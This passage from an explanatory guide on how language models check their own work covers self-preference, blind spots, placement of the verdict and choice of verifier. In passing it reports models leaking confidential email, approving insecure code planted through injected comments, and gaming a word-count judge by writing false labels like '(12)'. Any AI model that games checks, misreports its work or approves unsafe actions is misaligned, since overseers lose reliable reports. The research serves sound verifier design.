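Both findings fit the familiarity explanation, but the test didn't include the model with the strongest self-preference. One of the four models, oasst-pythia-12b, clearly favoured familiar text but slightly undervalued its own answers, so favouring familiar text doesn't always lead a model to overvalue its own answers. The evidence is also correlational. The study didn't change an answer's perplexity while keeping its content the same, and a low-perplexity answer may differ from its rival in other ways that lead a model to favour it.

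Familiarity probably isn't the only reason models are lenient toward their own code. In a later study of nine open-weight judges, Pombal and colleagues sorted outputs into quarters by perplexity. They then divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate for unrelated models' failures, so a ratio of 1 means no favour. In the most familiar quarter, which had the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 for code (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 for medical answers and 0.94 for simple instructions such as "use no commas". Quarters are coarse, though, so a judge's own code may still have been more familiar than other code in the same quarter.

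*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removes writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored one another's selections. The models had recognisable tastes, and a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. But when the judges weren't told which model had made each selection, self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for quality and strictness. They treat this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, but the test is indirect. They didn't measure perplexity, and every selection used sentences from the same list in shuffled order, so a selection could be typical of a model without being text to which the model assigns high probability.

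Most of this evidence concerns whole answers. To test a step-by-step verifier, a builder can write the same wrong step in the model's usual wording and in an awkward one, and confirm that the perplexities differ. If the verifier rejects the wrong step (740) more often in the awkward version, familiarity is contributing to the leniency. The builder should run the same test on the correct step (720), because awkward wording may make the verifier reject any step more often, right or wrong.

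### The model recognises its own work

A judge could also rate its own text higher because it recognises the text as its own.

Panickssery and colleagues examined both links in 2024, using news summaries and three models that are now old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Without special training, GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those written by people or the other models with 73.5% accuracy. They then used 500 articles to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and accuracy rose above 90%. A model's preference for its own summaries increased roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them.

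They also tried to rule out other explanations. The fine-tuned models' new summaries were not generally preferred to the old ones, so better writing did not explain the result. Results for other copies of the models, trained on unrelated tasks such as comparing text length or counting vowels, fell on the same line.

That last result is less reassuring than it seems, because a third factor that affected both recognition and preference would also put every model on one line. Confidence could be that factor, since both scores were built from the probabilities that a model gave to its choices, and fine-tuning made those choices more confident. Some of the choices were also unstable to begin with. Llama 2 reversed its pick in 89% of pairs when the two summaries swapped places. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes preference.

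Later work by Roytburg and colleagues weakens the case further. They reran four earlier studies of self-preference, including the summary comparisons from this one. Across the four, their control for difficult questions removed most of the measured effect, though not all of it, so there is much less bias for recognition to explain. The correlation in the fine-tuned models remains, but it doesn't establish that recognition causes the bias.

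Newer evidence is mixed. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each output. Judges wrongly passed failing code 1.88 times as often when they recognised it as their own as when it came from unrelated models. When they did not recognise their own code, the ratio was 0.72. For simple instructions, the two ratios were much closer, at 1.16 and 1.09. The large gap for code may not mean that recognition causes leniency, because the judges may have claimed programs that looked right to them and denied writing those that looked wrong.

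If recognition were the main cause, naming the author should increase self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, naming the models behind medical answers reduced it by about 8%. But labels had the opposite effect in the experiment with story elements, where the researchers paired selections of similar quality and told each judge that a selection was either its own or another language model's. The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the selection. When the researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility.

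A judge's belief about who wrote an answer can therefore change its scores, at least on subjective tasks. It is unproven whether models form that belief unaided in a blind check and accept more errors as a result. In a conversation, they may not need to recognise their own writing, because the layout already implies who wrote what.

### What training may have taught the model

Much of the data used to train models to follow instructions consists of polished answers. These answers seldom show an assistant writing a wrong line and then retracting it, so a model trained on them may learn to continue from its mistakes.

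Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, looked for this gap by counting words such as "Wait" and "However" in training data. In five ordinary instruction datasets, the median example contained none. In two large collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. Tsui then gave 14 open models without reasoning training the same error in two places, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often they still reached the right answer. He defines the *blind spot* as

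1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message).

It averaged 64.5%, which means that moving an error into the model's own reply removed almost two thirds of the successes.

To test whether training was responsible, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections. The blind spot shrank by an average of 76.0% across three test sets. Fewer than 2% of the traces were mathematical, yet the model improved on mathematics, so it had apparently learned a habit of going back over its work rather than new facts. This is the best evidence that training causes the blind spot, because the experiment changed the training and measured the effect.

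It is easy to read too much into the size of the improvement. The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be small even when both accuracies are low. On errors taken from real model solutions, the fine-tuned Llama had a blind spot of 21% but recovered from only 23% of the errors in its own reply. Every test item also contained an error, so the experiment can't show whether the model began to "correct" right answers. Reasoning traces also teach a model more than correction, including writing longer working and eliminating options.

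Models trained without explicit corrections can still correct some of their own mistakes. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models not advertised as reasoning models also corrected some errors inserted into their work, occasionally with remarks such as "Wait a minute".

Reward for agreeable answers is a more speculative cause. Preference training teaches a model to produce answers that people or other models rate highly, so if raters like confident approval, the model may learn to approve. Tsui names preference for polished answers as a root cause, but his experiments don't isolate it. His main result counts against one version of the idea. A model that had learned to please users should be most lenient toward errors in the user's message, but the models he tested corrected those errors more often than their own. Preference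 training could still raise false acceptance regardless of whose error it is. A direct test would compare the same model just before and just after preference training, on the same correct and wrong steps.

Reinforcement learning on final answers could make a model more or less lenient. It rewards solutions that reach the right answer through bad steps, so it may teach the model to tolerate such steps. But a model that catches an error midway is more likely to earn the reward, so the same training may teach it to check its earlier steps. Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models, which favours the idea that training teaches checking. Weatherhead and colleagues, however, found that on open-ended tasks, reasoning models gained no more from reflection than other models did. Neither study isolates this kind of training or measures TPR and TNR before and after it, so any claim that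 it teaches leniency is still conjecture.

Training data may affect self-preference as well as leniency. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that how much a judge favours its own answers depends on both its later training data and the style of the answers.

### The model has knowledge that it does not use

A model sometimes misses an error it could have caught. Tsui placed errors in replies from Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off, and the model went on to reach the right answer only 11.7% of the time. When he added the word "Wait" after the error, it did so 86.8% of the time. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so it already had the necessary knowledge.

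Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for such knowledge inside the model. GPT-5 wrote an arithmetic mistake for each problem, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and the researchers inserted it into the reasoning of four open models, which then continued from there. In one case the model's reasoning carried the mistake through to a conclusion of 20 dollars, but its final answer was the correct 18 dollars. Nothing in the text acknowledged the mistake.

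On school word problems, the three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 recovered silently like this in 55–78% of runs and corrected the mistake openly in fewer than 6%. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected itself openly much more often. Silent recovery persisted on newly written problems, which tested whether the models had memorised the answers. It also persisted in two tests of whether the models had ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again. One test hid the question, and the other made the model begin its final answer with "Based on my thinking above".

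#### Reading and steering the internal signal

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers, its *activations*. A *linear probe* is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of these numbers. Phan and colleagues trained probes to separate silent recoveries from ordinary runs in which both the reasoning and the answer were right. The best probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.996 on both test sets. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen recovery a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary run, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

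The probes are not near-perfect error detectors. Every recovery followed corrupted reasoning and every ordinary run followed sound reasoning, so a probe could tell them apart just by detecting the corruption. The researchers reply that corrupted runs with recovery also differ internally from corrupted runs without it.

Steering gives stronger evidence, because it changes the activations and observes what the model does. The researchers averaged the activations over many runs and computed a direction:

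v = average in silent recoveries − average in ordinary runs.

While the model was generating text, α × v was added to its activations. A positive α pushes the model towards the state associated with recovery, and a negative α pushes it away. The tokens that v makes more likely include "Wait", "However" and "Nope".

Qwen3-4B's accuracy on word problems with inserted mistakes rose from 77% to nearly 90% with α = 1 and fell to just above 50% with α = −1. Steering had a smaller effect on checking. On ProcessBench, the share of flawed solutions in which the models located the error rose by about 5 percentage points. In a few cases, steering also made a model reject more correct solutions, so part of the gain may come from greater strictness.

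#### Natural errors are different

The main objection comes from the same study, where silent recovery from the models' own mistakes occurred in only 1.9% of runs for one model and under 1% for the rest. These percentages include the many runs with no mistake to recover from. For runs in which the reasoning ended wrong, the published figures imply recovery rates of roughly 5–11% on school word problems and 0–9% on MATH500, though some of these rates are based on only a handful of runs.

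Tsui found something similar with a different method. When he showed models their own natural errors as if a user had written them, they caught 4.3–10.8%. He treats this as a lower bound, since a model may miss an error for reasons other than lack of knowledge. The two studies measure different things, but neither finds much hidden ability to fix natural errors.

This makes sense because an inserted error such as 3 + 4 = 6 usually lands in a problem the model can solve, while natural errors are concentrated in problems it finds hard. Together with the 79.0% from the medical questions, these results suggest that when a self-check misses the model's own error, the best first guess is that the model repeated its mistake. Results on inserted errors alone would suggest, too optimistically, that the model only needs a reminder.

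### Match the remedy to the cause

The re-solving test is a good place to start because it needs no access to the model's internals. It divides false acceptances into those where the model makes the same mistake again and those where it gets the right answer when it can't see the old one. A reminder or a change of label is unlikely to help much with the first group. The other tests are most useful for the second group, where the model was able to solve the problem but something about the check kept it from using that ability.

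Each test should include correct steps as well as wrong ones, to show whether a reworded step, a new label or an extra "Wait" makes the verifier more accurate or only stricter.

Some fixes work even when the cause is unknown. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, and self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. Using a more capable judge is less dependable. Across their 20 models, the more capable ones often showed no less self-preference, and sometimes showed more.

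| Cause | Test | Result that points to it | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated mistake | Hide the answer and have the model solve the problem again; give the problem to an unrelated model too | The model returns to its error more often than the unrelated model makes it | Add new evidence: a tool, a reference solution, another model or a narrower question |
| Guessing | Run the same check several times | The verdict keeps changing | Treat the step as undecided and get outside evidence |
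| Familiar text | Write the same wrong step in usual and unusual wording | The verifier accepts the usual wording more often | Put all work into a neutral, standard form before checking |
| Recognition of its own work | In a fresh session, label the same step as the model's own or as another model's | Acceptance follows the label | Remove names and other signs of authorship |
| Habit from training | Test the model before and after the suspected training, on the same steps | TNR changes but problem-solving ability doesn't | Fine-tune on labelled errors and corrections, or use a verifier with different training |
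| Unused knowledge | Have the model redo the step before it gives a verdict | It calculates 720, although it had accepted 740 | Require a fresh calculation and a comparison before the verdict; steer the activations if the weights are available |

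## Choose where in the conversation to ask for the verdict

The same model can give a different verdict on the same work depending on where in the conversation the builder asks for it. The verdict usually comes in one of four places. A reasoning model may check an answer in its reasoning before it replies. It can solve the problem and rate the solution in the same reply. The user can ask for a rating in a follow-up question. Or the builder can open a fresh context (a new conversation with no history) and paste the work into the user's message.

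If a model has just written 144 × 5 = 740 in the library bill, that line is part of its own output in the first three places, but in a fresh context it is something a user has asked the model to examine. Moving the check to a fresh context can therefore remove leniency that comes from the layout of the conversation, though it won't help a model that would multiply wrongly again.

### Inside the reasoning

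In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), steps where reasoning models checked their work, with remarks such as "let me reconsider", often made up about a third of the reasoning or more. These steps were most common on MATH500, which is easier than the AIME competition problems in the same study, so the amount of checking is a poor guide to how much an answer needs it.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this checking changes the answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked each point where a solution reached a possible final answer, and people judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. The researchers counted the text between one answer and the next as a reflection. Over 90% of reflections ended with the same answer as before, and for most models fewer than 2%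 turned a wrong answer into a right one.

The 2% sounds worse than it is, because a good check should confirm correct answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right on the first attempt, and reflects three times on each. If it repairs 5 of the 20 wrong answers, only 5 of its 300 reflections (1.7%) are corrections, but it has fixed a quarter of its mistakes. To judge the check, a builder needs to look at the cases where the first answer was wrong.

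For two small models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned on reasoning traces, the chance that a wrong answer was followed by a right one was 3.6–5.9% per reflection. A stronger model, Qwen3-8B, did better. The researchers stopped its reasoning at the first answer and compared its accuracy with that of the full reasoning. The last column here is worked out from the other two:

| Test | Stopped at first answer | Full reasoning | Wrong first answers repaired, net |
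|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| OlympiadBench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |

These shares are probably a little too high, because the small model that detected the first answer may sometimes have stopped the reasoning too early. Even so, reflection repaired about half of the mistakes on the easiest test and less than a fifth on the three hardest. An answer that the model keeps after reflecting on a hard problem may therefore still be wrong.

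Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning, which offers some evidence on whether such training teaches models to check. First-answer accuracy rose by 4.6 points in one and 7.7 in the other, while the gain from later reflections rose by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. But a model can also catch a mistake before it reaches any answer, which would raise first-answer accuracy. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) looked at such local checks and found that where a model rechecked a step and explicitly corrected it, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. That figure excludes errors that no check caught.

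Checking inside the reasoning is therefore worth keeping to improve answers, but it is a poor substitute for a verdict because the builder can't easily tell a real check from a restatement.

### In the same reply or a follow-up question

Khullar and colleagues compared the other three placements, using ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in 2024 and 2025. Their main test used SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests that show whether a fix works. Each model wrote a patch, then rated its correctness on a ten-point scale. In the same-reply layout, the model gave both the patch and the rating in response to one request. In the follow-up layout, the patch appeared as the model's previous message and the user asked for a rating. In the fresh context, the user presented the patch as "a proposed code patch".

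The researchers summarised the ratings with AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. If two working patches are rated 9 and 7 and two faulty ones 6 and 3, the working patch gets the higher rating in all four pairings, so the AUROC is 1. Raising every rating by one point changes neither the order nor the AUROC. If only the faulty patches gain two points, one of them is now rated 8, above the working patch rated 7, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. A drop in AUROC therefore means that the ratings have become worse at separating good work from bad, which a uniform rise in ratings would not cause.

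Out of every 100 pairings, the ratings put about 1 in the wrong order in the fresh context (AUROC 0.99), 11 in the same reply (0.89) and 8 in the follow-up (0.92).

The paper is unclear about which models produced these scores. One passage gives 0.99 as the fresh-context score for patches that the rating model wrote itself. Another gives 0.99 for patches from elsewhere and names Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater. According to the caption of the corresponding figure, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, 0.89 and 0.92 are GPT-5's scores, the 0.99 may be partly or wholly Claude's, and some of the fall could be a difference between the two models. GPT-5's fresh-context ratings hardly moved, according to the caption, while its ratings of its own faulty patches rose in the other layouts. That supports the direction of the effect, but its exact size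 is uncertain.

#### Unsafe code and actions

A second test measured whether models would approve dangerous work. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in a software project that told the model to write insecure code, and kept only the patches where it did. In one setting, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve such a patch. Approvals increased most in the follow-up layout, but AUROC was lowest in the same-reply layout, so neither is clearly safer.

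Every patch in this test was insecure, so the results show more false acceptances but not whether the models also became more willing to approve safe code. Only the SWE-bench test had both working and faulty patches.

In a simulated office where models could read and send email, they sometimes leaked confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context but 0 when the leak appeared as the model's own action. Such reversals were rare, but they were five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction.

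Changing only the stated author of a patch, while keeping the patch in the user's message, typically moved a model's average ratings by no more than half a point. Removing the author's name from a follow-up question is therefore unlikely to remove the bias, because the conversation's layout still implies who wrote the patch. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget didn't consistently reduce the bias either.

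#### Why fixed test material can hide the problem

Khullar and colleagues also varied who had actually written the work. A test is *on-policy* when the model judges work it has just produced, and *off-policy* when it judges fixed material from another source. This distinction is separate from the layout because a researcher can insert another model's patch into a conversation as if it were the verifier's own reply.

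On code, the bias was strongest on-policy and often vanished off-policy. With fixed material, the same-reply and follow-up layouts both had an AUROC of 0.99, as good as a fresh context. So a builder who tested a follow-up question only on a stored set of patches would conclude that it was safe to use. In one off-policy test on the harmfulness of essays, seven of the ten models on average judged the essays more harshly when the layout presented them as their own.

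Off-policy tests sometimes detect the effect. In 200 prepared scenarios, half of them scam emails, models rated some risky actions more leniently when the layout presented those actions as their own. But an off-policy test that finds no leniency doesn't rule out the bias.

The study's conversations were short, and the bias may grow or shrink over a long session. The follow-up layout also restored the patch without the hidden reasoning behind it, so the effect could be larger in a real session where that reasoning is still present.

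### Why moving the text helps

Two other studies isolate the message role, which marks text as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself.

Tsui's Self-Correction Bench measured an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models when an error moved from the user's message into the model's own reply. The blind spot was smaller in two commercial models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

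Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, but this requires inserting text into the model's reply, which most commercial models don't allow.

Tsui then looked for the effect of the role inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. He averaged the difference in activations between errors in the model's reply and the same errors in the user's message:

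d = average(error in own reply − same error in user's message).

Subtracting a multiple of d while the model processed its own error made it correct more errors, and larger multiples had a larger effect up to a point. A random direction of the same size had little effect. A direction calculated from school word problems also worked on other kinds of error. The role of the message therefore seems to affect correction directly in these two models. "Wait" barely moved the activations along d, so it must work mainly in some other way.

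Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether a model would say that a particular claim was wrong, which is closer to what a verifier has to do. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked it to audit its work. In the other versions, they also repeated the claim, character for character, as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. A separate model judged whether the reply explicitly rejected the claim. These are the rates for five of the nine models on arithmetic, with 30 problems each:

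| Model | Own reasoning only | Repeated in user's message | Repeated in system memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67% | 73% | 90% |

At least one change of role produced a significant increase in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. The researchers also checked whether the increases came simply from repeating the claim, which could have drawn attention to it. For Qwen2.5-72B, a second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by 7 points, which was not significant. Putting the claim in a neutral wrapper with no new role raised the rate from 17% to 40%, and presenting the claim as memory raised the rate to 70%. Part of the benefit therefore comes from marking the claim as a separate object, and part from the new role.

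Warning the same model in the prompt that its intermediate arithmetic might be wrong didn't work, and the rate fell to zero. The model often recalculated the right answer without mentioning the false claim. That omission matters little to someone who only wants a better answer, but a verifier that works out 720 also needs to reject 740. The share of correct final answers didn't change significantly across the role changes.

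The experiment probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use. Chen, Su and colleagues selected problems on which the model had already failed to correct the wrong claim unprompted, and they repeated that claim back to it. A builder wouldn't know which claim to repeat. Quoting every step back would get around this, but most of the quoted steps would be correct, and the study doesn't measure how many of those the model would wrongly reject.

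The wording around the pasted text also matters. In a related test, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim from system memory 3% of the time by default, and 70% of the time when the prompt told it to treat the memory as true and not to verify it. Introducing the work as "the approved solution" in a fresh context could bring back the leniency that the new layout was meant to remove.

### How much a fresh context helps in a full review

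Results on a whole review are less impressive. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. The share of planted errors found serves as the TNR here:

| Review | Planted errors found | Other problems reported, per piece | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
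| Same session | 28.3% | 4.2 | 27.1% |
| Second review in the same session | 22.7% | 4.4 | 21.7% |
| Fresh session with the original request | 21.8% | 3.2 | 23.8% |
| Fresh session with the work only | 27.1% | 3.1 | 28.6% |

The review in the fresh session found no more of the planted errors than the first review in the same session. It reported fewer other problems, which explains its slightly higher F1, but the difference in F1 was not significant (p = 0.26). Some of those other problems may have been real, since nobody had checked that the work was otherwise free of errors. The clearest result is that a second review in the same session did worse than one in a fresh session.

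An earlier version of the paper reported a significant advantage over the first review. Song later excluded one same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that saved the results, so they may not have been genuine model output. The remaining same-model records are also unverified. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a later analysis of the same sessions, Song (2026) also points out that the same-session reviewer could see the original request but the fresh one could not, so the comparison changes two things at once.

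These results don't contradict those of Khullar and colleagues, because the errors were planted rather than made by Claude. That made this partly an off-policy test, which often misses self-attribution bias. But the results show that a new session is not enough to make a good reviewer, since Claude still missed nearly three quarters of the errors.

### When the earlier conversation helps

A fresh context also removes information. Suppose the model wrote in its reasoning that it had estimated 740 without multiplying. A follow-up question in the same conversation might lead the model to report this, whereas a verifier given only the solution would have to find the error without that clue.

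In a *confession*, the model answers first, then receives a follow-up request to list the instructions it should have followed and report whether it met each one. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2025, training a model to write these reports with a reward for honesty alone. Admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer, so training doesn't penalize the model for confessing.

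*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to write sentences of set lengths. A weak model that was bad at counting words judged both the answers and the confessions. During training, the first model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The judge became worse at detecting failures from the answers, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. The model could easily admit a failure, and the judge could easily confirm it once the confession pointed to the sentence.

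In a later training run, the researchers tested several kinds of bad behaviour outside the training tasks. When the behaviour had occurred, the trained model was generally more likely to report it as a failure. Training changed little when the behaviour hadn't occurred, because even the untrained model seldom confessed to something it hadn't done. Results got worse on one test, which covered deliberately poor performance. Most of the apparent misses on that test were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not its reason.

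This is an exception to the case for a fresh context, but mainly for intentional misbehavior. Barak and colleagues report that confessions fail more often when the model was confused than when it misbehaved intentionally. A model can report cheating on a test because the evidence is in its context, but if it has calculated 144 × 5 as 740 without detecting the error, it has nothing to report. The method also relies on special training, so its results don't show that an ordinary model will review its reply honestly when a user asks.

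Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may report more accurately when it has access to the internal state that produced its answer. They leave open whether confessions are more accurate on the model's own transcripts than on another model's. Without that comparison, or one between a confession and a verdict from a fresh context given the same transcript, we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the shared context and how much from the training.

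A builder can use a confession as an extra reason to reject work and still leave approval to a fresh context. If the fresh check rejects 60% of errors and the confession reveals a quarter of the errors that check misses, the combined TNR is 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 70%. False confessions cause more correct work to be rejected, so the builder needs to measure the TPR again. A confession that reports no problem should never overrule a rejection.

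### Compare the layouts on the model's own work

Before choosing a placement, it helps to write out the alternatives with the same marking criteria in each:

| Placement | Where the solution is | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the reasoning | In the model's unfinished reasoning | Solve the problem and check the work along the way |
| Same reply | Earlier in the reply that will contain the verdict | Solve the problem, then say whether each step is correct |
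| Follow-up | In the model's previous message | Say whether each step above is correct |
| Fresh context | In the user's message, after the problem | Here is a proposed solution; say whether each step is correct |

Writing them out also exposes accidental differences. If the fresh context includes the problem and a list of common mistakes while the follow-up includes neither, you can't tell which difference caused a higher TNR.

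The test should then use solutions that the model has just written. The simplest design is to save each conversation, continue one copy with the follow-up question, and paste the solution into a new conversation for the fresh check, so that every solution gets a verdict under both layouts. Solutions from a combined solve-and-check request can go through the fresh check the same way. Checks inside the reasoning need a different measure, such as the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects.

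Judging the same solutions twice also gives a more precise comparison. Suppose the model has written 100 solutions known to be wrong, one per problem:

| | Follow-up accepts | Follow-up rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context accepts | 35 | 5 |
| Fresh context rejects | 20 | 40 |

The fresh context accepts 40 and the follow-up 55, so the TNR is 60% in one and 45% in the other. Write b and c for the two disagreement counts, here 20 and 5, and n for the number of wrong solutions. The 95% margin on the difference is roughly

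1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n.

That gives a margin of 9 points either side of the 15-point difference. With two separate sets of 100 solutions, the margin would be about 14 points, and you couldn't reliably distinguish the 15-point difference from the effect of one set being slightly easier. The same calculation on correct solutions shows whether the fresh context also makes the model more likely to reject good work.

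If the verifier gives scores, the builder should also use these on-policy results to set the acceptance threshold. Suppose faulty patches from a stored set score 5 on average and the threshold is 7. If the model's own faulty patches gain two points in the follow-up layout, a typical one will reach the threshold, and the off-policy test would not have revealed this.

A follow-up sometimes costs less because the system can reuse its stored processing of the conversation. In a long session, though, a fresh context may contain much less text. Song estimates about 5,000 tokens for a typical piece of work, compared with 50,000 or more for the session that produced it.

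A fresh context is the better default for the verdict, unless an on-policy test shows otherwise. Anthropic's *Best practices* guide for its coding agent, Claude Code, recommends a reviewer that sees only the changes and the criteria, not the reasoning behind the changes. It also warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, so the request should limit findings to problems with correctness or the stated requirements. When the fault may lie in how the agent worked, such as a skipped test or an unauthorised command, the reviewer also needs a record of the agent's actions. The builder can paste that record into the user's message as material to examine.

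## Choose the verifier

A model that checks its own work in a fresh context may still get 144 × 5 wrong again. A related model, trained on much the same data, may make the same mistake. An unrelated model is less likely to, and a calculator won't make it at all. Few tasks can be checked with a calculator, though, so a builder often has to choose between imperfect verifiers.

### Measure what the check adds

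*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compares verifiers by *verifier gain*, the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the generator's accuracy. The lenient verifier in the earlier example has a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 25%, and its generator is right 92% of the time. Of the answers the verifier accepts, 93.6% are right, so its gain is 1.6 points. Raising the TNR to 90% would increase the gain to 7.1 points, and a perfect verifier would have a gain of 8 points.

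With e for the generator's error rate and J for Youden's J (TPR + TNR − 1), the gain works out to

e × (1 − e) × J ÷ share of answers accepted.

The gain therefore depends on the generator as well as the verifier. The same lenient verifier would gain 5.5 points on a generator that is right 60% of the time, because there are more errors to remove. Comparing verifiers by their gains is fair only when they all check the same generator.

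Lu and colleagues also use the gain to predict how much accuracy improves when the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts. Across 144 pairings of 12 models, the prediction tracked the real improvement, more closely with ten attempts than with three. It can still overestimate the improvement for a particular system. If the generator fails the same 8% of questions every time, the verifier eventually accepts a wrong answer to each of them, and accuracy stays at 92%. A builder who discards rejected answers, or sends them to a person, gets the full gain on the answers that remain.

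### Self-checks gained least

The study tested 37 open-weight models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks that include Sudoku, school mathematics, and factual questions. Models checked their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families.

Cross-family checking gained the most and self-checking the least. Self-checking gained almost nothing for the strongest reasoning models, in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

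Similarity seems to matter even between models from different families. Lu and colleagues turned each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measured how close two models' solutions to the same problems were. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more alike. In cross-family pairs, the gain also fell clearly as similarity rose.

Reasoning post-training, which uses reinforcement learning to improve how a model works through problems, widened the difference. Afterward, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-checks, but they became more useful as verifiers for other model families.

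Lu and colleagues suggest that this pattern, which looks like self-preference, arises because reasoning models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Suppose a model makes 20 errors and catches 12 as it works. Only the other 8 are left for a later self-check. The same kind of check has already missed them, so the later one will probably miss most of them too, even if the model has no preference for its own work.

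That can't be the whole explanation, because post-training also made Qwen2.5's self-checks more lenient, and Qwen2.5 hardly ever writes such phrases. Counting phrases is also a crude measure of checking.

### Strong models make errors that are harder to catch

Part of the pattern may have nothing to do with whether a model is checking its own answer. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. As generators got stronger, the verifiers' TNR fell sharply, while their TPR rose slightly. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong mathematical solutions but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's.

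The researchers calculated TNR only on problems where every generator had produced at least one wrong answer, so harder problems don't explain the drop. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which gives a verifier something to notice, whereas strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as a missed case, and then reason consistently from it.

Verifiers had a higher TPR on easier problems, meaning they accepted more of the right answers, but their TNR showed no consistent trend with difficulty. Case studies suggest that the TPR falls on hard problems because a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares the results, so its own wrong answer leads it to reject a right one. The check contained a mistake of this kind in 39.1% of the cases where a verifier wrongly rejected a right answer to a hard problem.

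This can distort a simple comparison between a model's own errors and other models' errors. Imagine one strong model and two weak ones, and suppose that every verifier rejects 20% of the strong model's errors and 60% of the weak models' errors, whoever wrote them:

| Verifier | TNR on its own errors | Average TNR on the others' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 20% | 60% |
| Either weak model | 60% | 40% |

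The strong model appears to be lenient on its own work and the weak ones appear to be harsh on theirs, even though authorship has no effect. The similarity result has the same weakness, since two strong models often solve a problem in similar ways and make subtle errors when they fail.

Lu and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence for self-checks adding little than for favouritism being the reason. The own-error effect in Jin and colleagues' medical study is harder to explain by such differences between generators, because the study adjusted for them.

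#### When a stronger verifier is worth the money

A more capable verifier helps most on problems of medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that balanced accuracy on these problems rose steadily with the verifier's own problem-solving ability, but on hard mathematics it levelled off at around 65%. When the generator was strong, GPT-4o was barely more useful as a verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 points.

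A strong verifier can sometimes make up for a smaller generator. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before checking and by 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern is more likely than the exact numbers to hold for other models.

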